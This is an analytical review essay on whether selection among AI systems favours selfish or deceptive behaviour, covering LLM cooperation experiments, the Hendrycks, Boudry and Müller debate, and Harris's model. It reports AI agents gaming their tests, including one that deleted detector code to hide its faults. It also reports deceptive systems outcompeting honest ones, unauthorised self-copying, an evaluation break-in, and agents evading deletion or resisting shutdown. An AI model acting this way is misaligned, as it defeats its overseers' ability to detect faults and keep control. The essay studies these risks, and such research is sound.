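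The argument depends heavily on the difference between 2.34 and 2.33, which may well be noise with 15 games per pairing. If the true figure were 2.30 instead of 2.34, benevolent agents would need to make up more than a third of the population before they could spread. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled their games 2,000 times, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of the samples with messages. The table is therefore more useful as an illustration of what selection can do than as a forecast about these personas.

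### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

An agent can also cooperate regardless of whether cooperation benefits it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in which six players try to prevent a shared disaster. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If total contributions fall short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability *p*.

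Each player keeps 20 for certain if all six contribute a fair share of 20, and 40(1 − *p*) on average if nobody contributes. These payoffs are equal at *p* = 1/2, so a group that wants the highest average payoff should contribute nothing below that risk and 20 each above it. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half their games at a 90% risk and never at a 10% risk.

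Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero, while the fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more. At zero risk, where a contribution helps nobody, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still gave 20.9 units, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.0, Qwen3-235B 18.0 and Grok 37.4. When asked separately which choice had the higher payoff, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly for each risk, so poor arithmetic does not fully explain why their contributions hardly changed across the risks above zero.

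Huynh and colleagues also grouped one model with five scripted partners. When the partners always gave 0, the group could not reach the target, and when they always gave 4, it reached the target without the model's help, so the model's best choice in both cases was to give nothing. No model did this consistently. Some early contributions make sense while an agent is still learning what its partners do, but Qwen and Grok kept contributing after the outcome could no longer change, giving between 8 and 16 units per game from then on. The other three models mostly stopped at that point, so they responded to their partners' behavior even though they did not respond to the risk.

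Simulated copying then favoured different models in small and large populations. Everyone in a group faces the same lottery, so whoever contributes less earns more than the others, even if the group misses its target as a result. In a population of six, which forms a single group, selection favoured Qwen. It typically contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. At a 90% risk, the selected groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random.

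In a population of 30 that mixed at random into groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its share. In such a population, an agent that causes its own group to fail falls behind agents in other groups. The winner changed once the population reached seven or eight, for much the same reason that a coercive strategy can beat one opponent and still lose to a population. A larger population helped cooperation here, but larger groups harmed it in simulations by Willis and colleagues. However, Huynh and colleagues found that the winners could change if selection was weak or they removed one of the candidate models.

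### Simulated worlds without inheritance

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes Emergence World, a platform from the AI company Emergence on which agents live together for weeks. The company's researchers attribute the agents' crimes to the time they had to "evolve distinct personality traits". According to Euronews (2026), the rules forbade theft, arson, violence, deception and hoarding. Agents had to earn energy, and died if they ran out or a council voted them out.

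The agents face scarcity and can die, but the rules Euronews describes don't provide for reproduction, which natural selection requires. If survivors leave no copies, the traits that helped them survive aren't passed on, and "evolve" means only that agents changed over time. The crimes may be evidence of how models behave under prolonged scarcity, but not of which behaviour competition would spread. It is also hard to attribute differences between the worlds to the models without many repeated runs, since five runs of one model in the donor game had very different results.

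### Training, wording or textbook knowledge

Some of the cooperation probably comes from how companies train their models. Under Zúñiga Bolívar's default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced almost the same results as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a year earlier under the same protocol, with aggressive takeovers in 2% and 4% of runs. But models from the same company can differ. One OpenAI model was the least cooperative of three in the donor game, and another was the most cooperative of four in the Moran process, although the games also differed. Training also doesn't make models cooperate unconditionally. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models selfish goals in single-round social dilemmas, and all six defected throughout.

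The evidence that wording affects contributions is more direct. Huynh and colleagues first removed the game's name and moral phrases such as "must", and most models kept contributing at zero risk. They then added an opening statement that only the player's own cash payoff mattered. Claude's contribution at zero risk fell from 18.0 to 0.3 units, Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4 and Qwen's from 18.1 to 4.8. Much of these models' apparent disposition to cooperate was their default behaviour when the prompt gave them no goal.

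Familiarity with textbook games is harder to rule out. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the standard advice for playing it appear throughout models' training data, and Vallinder and Hughes warn that one model may have seen more of a given game than another. When Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the game as an ordinary situation, aggressive takeovers in even populations became more common for all four models, rising from 2% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is consistent with models cooperating partly because they recognise the game. However, the models also had to translate their strategies back into the original game, which may have contributed to the change.

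### When training changes the weights

In all these experiments the models' weights stayed fixed, and selection acted on strategies, personas or the choice of model. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) changed the weights through self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior raised an agent's own score. To limit the effect of the models' textbook knowledge of the game, they removed the name of the Prisoner's Dilemma and called the two moves A and B.

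Every model tested started out more cooperative than a purely greedy player and drifted to greedy play. In one game, agents divide coins, and a rock-paper-scissors hand determines who values them more. The agents truthfully told each other how much the coins were worth to them, and then each tried to take them all. An agent trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, learned to exploit it. The trained agent sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for less.

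This is training, not the copying of winners, so it does not settle what selection among many sets of weights would do. But both processes reward an agent for its own payoff, so either could remove a cooperative habit that lowers the agent's payoff. Reciprocity is more likely to survive. Piche and colleagues also tried a training rule called Advantage Alignment, which takes into account how each move affects the opponent's payoff and how well the agent has been doing so far. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and defected against constant defectors. However, two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play. New agents trained to exploit the fixed Advantage Alignment agents ended up cooperating with them instead, because that gave them a higher payoff.

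## Would selection among AI systems favour those that act against humans?

In the experiments with language models, researchers decided which agents to copy and why. Hendrycks asks what happens when competing companies, armies and ordinary users do the copying. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably have no motive to cooperate with people. Much of the later debate consists of replies to him, and the two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest.

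### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks's argument has four premises:

1. AI populations will meet Lewontin's three conditions, so selection will act on them.
2. Competition among companies and among armies will weaken the safety measures that could hold selection in check.
3. Selection usually favours selfish traits.
4. The mechanisms that lead people and animals to cooperate will not lead AIs to cooperate with humans.

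If all four are true, the AIs with the most influence will be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic systems, but selfish ones will outcompete them.

The first premise requires only that AI systems vary, that new ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread further than others. Systems will vary because buyers want AI for different jobs. A new system may resemble earlier ones because a developer edited an old version or because one AI imitated another. All this seems right, but it is also true of cars and chairs. Hendrycks thinks AI differs in speed, because many generations of software could pass in the time it takes to raise one human.

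He supports the second premise with the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning is much harder to follow. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. Developers accepted each loss of transparency because the new systems performed better. This history supports the claim that developers tend to choose performance over transparency, but it is weaker evidence about harm, since AlphaZero is harder to understand than Deep Blue but no more dangerous.

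The third premise rests partly on a comparison between two business agents, one instructed never to break the law and the other instructed not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options, plus illegal ones. If breaking a law gains it 10 when undetected and loses it 100 when caught, doing so is profitable on average whenever the chance of detection is below about 9%. When the chance is higher, the second agent can obey the law and earn as much as the first, so it never does worse. But the first agent may do better if the second misjudges the odds or if customers will pay extra for an agent they can trust.

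Hendrycks adds other traits that could help an AI spread, such as appearing more useful than it is or becoming awkward to switch off. But he uses "selfish" very broadly. An AI that takes over a person's job often counts as selfish in his sense, even if it does the job well and nobody has deceived anyone. This broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfishness, but it also makes that result less worrying.

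### Why cooperation might leave humans out

Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation, but Hendrycks argues that each of the mechanisms behind it would fail to protect people.

Reciprocity works while both sides have something to offer. In Nowak's rule, direct reciprocity requires *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the probability of meeting again, *c* is what an AI gives up to help a person, and *b* is what the person's help in return is worth to the AI. As AIs become more capable, *b* shrinks. Once it falls below *c*, the ratio *c*/*b* exceeds 1, and no probability can be high enough. Hendrycks compares this to our relations with ravens, with which people rarely cooperate. AIs could still have plenty to offer one another.

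Kin selection favours helping another only when *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is how related the two are, *c* is the helper's loss in fitness and *b* is the recipient's gain. Humans and AIs have a relatedness of roughly zero, so kin selection would not favour AIs that give up any fitness to help humans. It would instead lead copies of the same program to favour each other over us. Group selection favours groups that include humans only if the humans make them more successful than groups of AIs alone. It also tends to make groups hostile to outsiders, as with chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and attack other troops.

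The remaining hope is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks points out that this requires three things to be true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and an AI that knows them will act on them. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about a third. The second is less certain than it looks, because an AI that tried to maximise total pleasure might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds.

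These arguments describe a future in which AIs no longer need people. At present, people decide which systems to copy, and copying is about the most valuable thing anyone could offer a system under selection. As long as people keep that control, an AI that serves them has a large advantage, and the argument from reciprocity favours cooperating with humans. Whether selection would favour AIs that act against humans therefore depends largely on who controls the copying.

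### Dogs also meet the conditions

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He shows that AI will undergo selection in Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding, but then predicts selfishness, which is typical of selection that nobody guides. Hendrycks set aside the difference between guided and unguided selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs either way, but think guidance is decisive for what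 it produces.

Boudry and Friederich describe the difference using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In this framework, evolving populations vary along several dimensions, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is far from the typical Darwinian case in at least three ways.

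| | Typical evolution in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| **New variants** | Small, random changes | Often large, deliberate changes |
| **Inheritance** | From one or two parents | Ideas also pass between rival product lines |
| **Selection** | Nobody chooses | People choose, with some foresight |

The second row may be less reassuring than they suggest. They argue that selection weakens when lines of descent mix, which is plausible for complicated traits that build up over many generations. But a simple trick can spread faster when it passes directly between agents rather than only from parent to offspring. Cheating spread this way in Vaid's teams, where no agent had offspring.

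Boudry and Friederich put most weight on the last row. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, current AI is domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with variations. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

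Boudry and Friederich offer commercial aviation as a counterexample to the worry that a ruthless market could undo the breeders' good intentions. Flying became much safer over decades of competition between airlines, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents can ruin companies. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, exposed Pan Am's security failures and contributed to its bankruptcy. The comparison works best for harms that customers notice. A plane crash is public and kills the airline's own passengers, but an agent that misleads other people on its customer's behalf may cause no visible accident and leave the customer satisfied.

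An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness it was supposed to explain, and that a Darwinian version would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair reply to a story about a scheming AI, but it is weaker against deception that nobody intends. The digital organisms in Avida evolved to look slow in Charles Ofria's test without having any motives. However, they copied themselves, so they were never fully domesticated.

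Boudry and Friederich largely agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs were to start reproducing without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Such systems might seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", a term used for domestic animals that return to the wild.

Both papers treat selfishness as the danger. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao disagree in a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market gives some independent support for separating danger from selfishness. Accuracy collapsed when tokens cost money, even though no agent was pursuing its own interest, so selecting against selfishness would not have helped.

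### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues brought the argument to a wider scientific audience in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), warning about evolvable AI, meaning AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their breeder scenario, in which people control the copying, corresponds to domestication. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the ecosystem scenario as AI variants competing, recombining and spreading with little oversight. Tierra, with its self-copying programs, was a small, sealed version of such an ecosystem.

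Müller and colleagues doubt that breeders can keep control of a system they are breeding for intelligence, but they worry more about AI evolving in an ecosystem. A summary of their paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives several reasons, none of which requires AI to be as intelligent as a person. Evolution tends to produce selfish actors, and AI systems use resources that people also need, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert some of those resources from people. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because it can pass on what it has learned and redesign itself without waiting for chance mutations.

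Trying to delete such a system could make it harder to control. Suppose 1 copy in 10,000 can evade a removal program that deletes 99% of the other copies in each round. Evaders make up about 1% of the survivors after one round, half after two, and 99% after three. A weaker program that deleted only half of the other copies in each round would need 14 rounds to make evaders the majority. Strict control reduces the population quickly, but it also selects strongly for evasion, and any surviving evaders can multiply. This is why the Centre's summary calls for human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". The calculation assumes that some copies can already evade removal. If none can, a strict program may delete every copy before any evaders appear.

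### Many breeders, or none?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry responded to the PNAS paper in an essay and then in a shorter commentary, which the journal published in July 2026 with a reply. He welcomed the distinction between breeders and ecosystems as close to his own, but disagreed with the paper about which category current AI belongs in.

Müller and colleagues objected that the domestication analogy presumes central control. To them, selection among AI systems looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy and modify the model. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for obedience, but a platform that later adopts the model may select for engagement, and a criminal may select for the ability to attack computers.

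Boudry replies that selection by a thousand separate breeders is still breeding. Countless farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a common plan, and many did not realise they were selecting anything. Different breeders also want different things, so he thinks AI is less likely to converge on a single selfish type. If someone breeds an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from a human wish for profit, as it does with cigarettes.

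The point about diversity holds only where the breeders' wishes differ. Dog owners wanted hunters, guards and lapdogs, but nearly everyone who runs an AI agent wants it to be cheap. If cheaper agents tend to be more careless, thousands of independent choices could all favour careless agents. The cigarette comparison shows who is to blame for addictive AI, but blaming a human who wanted the money does not reduce the harm to people who cannot stop using it.

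Boudry and Friederich's account of culture is also compatible with the ecologists' view. They say that when people copy songs, superstitions or fads without much thought, the process is relatively blind, and it makes sense to ask what helps the fad spread instead of what helps the people. Much of the copying of AI prompts and settings may be like this, since a user who passes on a prompt because everyone else is using it has chosen it but hardly bred it.

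### Would feral AI resemble computer viruses?

Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, through an accident or a malicious release, and that they would be very hard to eradicate. But he doesn't expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses are the closest existing comparison, and for decades security companies have caught up after each new virus gained a temporary advantage. He expects well-behaved AIs to help hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey.

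Computer viruses are an odd comparison for evolving AI, because most of them spread without mutating. Boudry and Friederich themselves class most viruses as a marginal case of evolution for this reason. Some can alter their own code, but human programmers usually supply the new designs. The history of computer viruses therefore shows that defenders can keep up with human attackers, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would fare against programs that improved with every failed attempt to delete them.

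The comparison with parasites is true but offers little reassurance, because a parasite can do enormous damage without exterminating its host. Boudry notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. He also concedes that early humans were an exception to his rule about predators. They drove several species of large animals to extinction, which he attributes to humans being unusually intelligent and the animals much less so. Someone who expects AI to become far more intelligent than people will find that exception more relevant than the rule. Boudry answers that feral AIs would also have to compete with domesticated ones, so the outcome would depend on whether the domesticated AIs were at least as capable and stayed loyal.

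### How near is the danger?

The PNAS paper cites the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that research is moving towards an ecosystem. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, tests it and keeps the useful results. The agents improve the abilities that produce later agents. Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, and that no agent copies itself in the wild. He seems right about this example, which is evidence of open-ended improvement but not of loss of control.

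In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, though they accept that this ability did not come from evolution. Self-copying meets one requirement for an ecosystem, but the copies would also have to differ in heritable ways and keep running long enough for the differences to affect which ones multiply.

The two sides' claims about time also concern different outcomes. Boudry thinks that an AI would acquire a drive for dominance only if someone programmed it in or if it went through thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be true of a drive that has to evolve from nothing. Simpler harmful behaviour can spread much sooner, as it did within 25 rounds in the arithmetic market. Language models are also trained on text that describes many kinds of fraud, so selection can act on such behaviour from the start.

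Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed language model cannot really deceive, because deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth's false markings help its genes spread, whereas a model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This may be true of a chatbot in a single conversation, but it's false of an agent whose operator copies the settings of whichever agent won the most contracts, because lies that win contracts then lead to more copies.

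Much of the exchange concerns what to do while the danger remains uncertain. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that scientific uncertainty is not a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society, so they argue that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

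Boudry answers that this kind of caution has killed people. Opposition to nuclear power kept more polluting fuels in use, and the ban on Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, left children blind. He takes seriously a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks, but doubts that technical expertise in AI is enough to judge whether a machine would want to dominate anyone.

The declaration calls for cost-effective measures, so it does not support the much stronger demand to prepare for the worst regardless of cost. This hardly matters for the most obvious measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Boudry also wants. It matters more for the demand that human control over AI reproduction be complete and centralised. Taken literally, that demand would seem to rule out publishing any model weights, which would end a large amount of useful research and business.

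### Has uncontrolled selection already begun?

People download open-weight models, train them further or merge them with others, and publish the results for others to modify. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives reuse, fine-tuning and recombination as examples of evolutionary success for AI. Some models have many more descendants than others, so this probably amounts to selection in Lewontin's minimal sense. But a model may be popular because it runs on a cheap computer, has a generous licence or comes from a famous company. None of these harms anyone, and the last is not a feature of the model. The fact that a model has many descendants is therefore weak evidence that harmful traits are spreading.

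Chatbot personas come closer to the parasites of digital evolution. A user can often make a chatbot adopt a character by pasting in a block of text, then share the text for others to use. Each pasted copy works as offspring, and each edit as a mutation. A persona that makes people want to share it will spread whether or not it is good for them, without anyone having to retrain a model or control the population. Personas are therefore a plausible route to an ecosystem, but their popularity alone doesn't prove that one exists. Better evidence would be a record of successive versions showing that people copied a persona more often as it became more manipulative.

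AI systems can also escape supervision without selection. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A commenter on Boudry's essay took this as a sign that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the break-in, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The break-in is alarming for other reasons, but an escape becomes evolution only if the agents that escape leave more copies than those that do not.

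On present evidence, people are probably selecting AI systems in many places without much coordination, and some of that selection may favour harmful behaviour. But neither side in the PNAS exchange shows that any population of AI systems is feral, meaning that it reproduces and adapts without people.

### Testing the premises

Pilgrim and colleagues complain that arguments about AI evolution are largely abstract. Several of the premises are open to measurement, however, and an equation that Hendrycks mentions shows what to measure. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

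change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, *w̄* is the average number, and Δ*z* is the average difference between an individual and its copies. The first part measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second part measures changes that happen during copying.

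Suppose half the personas in a collection are manipulative, and people copy each of these three times and each of the others once. Selection then raises the manipulative share from 50% to 75%. If people edit out the manipulation in one of every three copies of a manipulative persona, the share stays at 50%. Boudry relies on this kind of effect when he says that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively. Researchers could test whether correction keeps pace with selection by recording which versions people copy and how they change them. They would also need a comparison with random copying, like the neutral condition in the arithmetic market.

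Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the line between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds. They want regulators to carry out an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. This seems sensible, since the same model could be harmless in one product and part of an evolving population in another.

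Researchers could test the second premise, that competition weakens safety, by checking whether developers shorten their safety tests when a rival is about to release a model, and whether more careful companies lose customers. Boudry cites an analysis in which Will Rinehart found that models score better on alignment tests over time even as companies race each other. This counts against Hendrycks's argument, provided the models have become better behaved and not merely better at recognising tests.

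To test the third premise, researchers could put honest and dishonest agents in the same market and vary how often somebody checks their work. They could then find the rate of checking at which honest agents start to outcompete dishonest ones, and compare it with an estimate of how often real customers check.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test because it concerns AIs that no longer gain anything from people. Experiments can show whether today's agents treat other AIs better than they treat humans, or stop cooperating with partners who have nothing left to offer. But today's agents still depend on people to copy them, and Hendrycks expects that dependence to disappear.

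## Does it make AI safe if humans decide which systems are copied?

People can breed AI systems for obedience, and Boudry expects them to keep doing so. But breeders can choose only among the candidates that appear, and can judge them only by what they observe. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this problem for AI systems that design their own successors. In the model, humans decide how many copies of each system to run but do not control which successors it designs.

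### Why fitness can fall under human selection

The Price equation, which separates the effect of selection from that of changes during copying, also applies when the trait is fitness itself. If *w* is the number of copies a system leaves, *w̄* is the average, and Δ*w* is the average difference in fitness between a system and its successors, then:

change in average *w* = Var(*w*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*w*)/*w̄*

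The first term measures selection. A variance is never negative, so selection alone never lowers average fitness. This is a version of Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930. The second term measures mutation, and it can be negative. Suppose half the systems leave 10 copies each and half leave 12. The average is 11 and the variance is 1, so selection adds 1/11, or about 0.09. If successors are on average 0.1 less fit than the systems that designed them, average fitness falls despite selection.

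Most DNA mutations are small, but an AI system may design a successor that has little in common with it, so the second term could be much larger than the first, in either direction. Harris therefore replaces biology's small, roughly reversible mutations with a tree. Each program is a branching point, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with a fixed probability. The process never returns to an earlier point on the tree.

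In this model, fitness is not guaranteed to rise. If every program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, humans have nothing better to choose, and fitness can fall towards zero.

A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Harris measures their long-run success by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line of descendants multiplies in each generation. If *Z*(*s*) is the size of the line after *s* generations, the exponent is the limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows, if that limit exists. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. A's line triples in the first generation and then stops growing, so B's line is larger from the seventh generation on. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 1.2, but a breeder who kept only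 the fitter program in the first generation would have discarded B.

### When fitness does rise

Harris proves that fitness will rise to its maximum under two further conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and at least a fixed fraction η of every program's successors must be "locked" copies, which have the same fitness as the program and only produce more copies of themselves. The second condition is called η-locking. A developer who keeps old versions running alongside new ones does something similar.

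Call the highest fitness the process can reach *f*\*, and take any level *a* slightly below it. The proof compares how fast three groups grow:

- Locked copies with fitness above *a* multiply by more than *a* in each generation.
- Programs with fitness of *a* or less multiply by at most *a*.
- Unlocked programs with fitness above *a* lose at least a fraction η of their successors to the locked group. The rest grow by a factor of at most (1 − η)*f*\*, which is less than *a* if *a* is close enough to *f*\*.

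The locked copies above *a* therefore outgrow everything else, and their share of the population approaches 100%. Since *a* can be as close to *f*\* as one likes, average fitness converges to *f*\*.

This argument fails without an upper limit on fitness. A new program can be so fit that its successors far outnumber all the locked copies made before it, and many of those successors may be very poor. Even with a limit, the theorem is about fitness, not safety. Harris points out that a population that is close to perfect on average may still be unacceptable if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

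### Deception as part of fitness

Humans control fitness in this model, but they may reward something they did not mean to. Harris considers systems whose fitness is the sum of two parts, real capability and success at deceiving their human evaluators. The two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive system is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. Under locking and limited fitness, selection drives both capability and deception to their highest reachable values.

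The following example is original to this text. An honest system has a usefulness of 10 and no deception, so its fitness is 10. A second system has a usefulness of 9 and gains 3 by deceiving its evaluators, so its fitness is 12. They start with equal shares of the population and copy themselves exactly. After ten generations the second system's share is

12¹⁰ ÷ (10¹⁰ + 12¹⁰) ≈ 86%.

The average fitness that evaluators see has risen throughout, from 11 to about 11.7, while average usefulness has fallen from 9.5 to about 9.1. This happened even though people controlled all the copying.

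If usefulness and deception can vary independently, as Harris assumes, a third system with a usefulness of 10 and a deception bonus of 3 will eventually appear. Its fitness of 13 lets it displace the other two. Users then regain the usefulness they lost, but the new system still deceives them.

The theorem assumes that deception is advantageous and that some system will eventually design a more deceptive successor. Most of the conclusion follows from those assumptions, so the theorem does not show that real systems will become deceptive. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, the merging of different systems' code, and any reaction by the AIs to human behaviour. It is useful because it shows that human control over copying does not remove the problem if the humans can be fooled.

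### Replacing judges with tests

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. A system would then gain nothing by seeming helpful or trustworthy. Selection could still favour systems that exploit flaws in the test, as Harris accepts, but it would no longer specifically favour those that deceive people.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a good case for judging this remedy, because people chose its tests and a computer scored them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent built on a language model whose weights stayed fixed. The system then repeated four steps:

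1. It picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement to its code.
3. The parent makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

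After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix bugs in real software. The original agent solved 20%. The agents could rewrite their own tools and working methods, but they could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, and Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour.

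In a separate run, the researchers used the system to try to fix a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. The software added special markers to the record of each real tool call, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating one. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding imaginary tool calls.

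One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It still made imaginary tool calls, but the detector could not find them because the agent had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. The best agent that had not gamed the score reached 1.67. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that such gaming was more frequent when the agents could see that code.

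The test was objective and there was no human judge for the agent to win over, yet the agent scored higher for a change that made the fault harder to detect. For someone relying on the score, this is much the same as deception. Objective criteria therefore remove one way of fooling an evaluator, but others remain.

Better tests can help. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave their agents one score to work with and used another, based on hidden data, to decide which agents to keep. In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites of its own code and accepted seven. The researchers then measured reward hacking on a kind of programming task not used in selection. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the rewritten one. An agent that people had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

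Nobody had selected directly against reward hacking. A plausible explanation is that agents whose solutions exploit the visible score tend to do badly on hidden data and so lose. This is encouraging, though nearly a third of the attempts still involved reward hacking. Hidden tests can also fail over a longer run, as in Avida, where some organisms got past a disguised test by behaving at random.

More searching doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *SpecBench* (2026) tracked coding agents as they searched for solutions and found that reward hacking persisted, and the most severe cases often got worse. A longer search gives an agent more chances to improve its program, but also to find a trick that passes the tests.

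A test also puts little selection pressure on qualities it doesn't measure. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolved the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. Security barely improved when the only criterion for selection was whether programs worked. Scoring security separately and keeping several candidates that balanced the two goals differently gave better results. But agents can game anything developers add to the score, so a safety score needs protection as much as a performance score does.

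### The dispute over breeding for intelligence

Boudry counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding because people chose its tests, and that fits the 2025 system. But *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a successor in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. An AI code reviewer grades the agents' work alongside the usual tests, and the reviewer improves from one stage of the search to the next. People still design the overall process, but they no longer write every selection standard.

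Müller and colleagues have a more basic objection to relying on breeders. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur colour, which did not affect whether people could control them. Developers breed AI for cognitive ability, but human control has depended on people being cleverer than what they control. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues describe breeding for this ability as "closing the very gap that enables human control".

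Boudry replies that people have spent decades breeding chess programs to play better. The programs now far outplay any grandmaster, and they are no harder to control than before. In his view, a drive for dominance does not come with intelligence.

The chess example shows that skill at a task can grow enormously without any loss of control. But a chess program can only choose moves, and the rules determine who won. A coding agent can edit files, run commands and sometimes change the system that scores it, as the agent that removed the markers did. That agent needed only enough skill to find the edit, not a drive for dominance. The relevant distinction is therefore whether a system can affect its own evaluation, which a chess program cannot do.

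Müller and colleagues also argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, because they cannot work out from the code or weights what a system will do. Tests of behaviour easily miss rare failures, and developers cannot select against a fault they have not seen. Suppose a system fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000. It has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, and developers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. If customers give its copies a million tasks a day, they can expect 100 failures a day.

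Boudry's other answer is that companies retrain models that deceive people, so deception lowers fitness. In the earlier example, if developers find and withdraw a share *q* of the deceptive copies in each generation, the deceptive system's fitness falls from 12 to 12(1 − *q*). Once *q* exceeds one sixth, this is lower than the honest system's fitness of 10, and the deceptive system dies out. At *q* = 20%, for example, its fitness is 9.6.

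But suppose a variant appears whose deception developers detect only half as often. They withdraw 10% of its copies, so its fitness is 10.8 and it spreads. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that escape it, as happens here. Retraining can keep deception down if detection improves at least as fast as new forms of deception appear. Boudry is right that correction counts as selection, but its success depends on the detection rate, which his argument does not establish.

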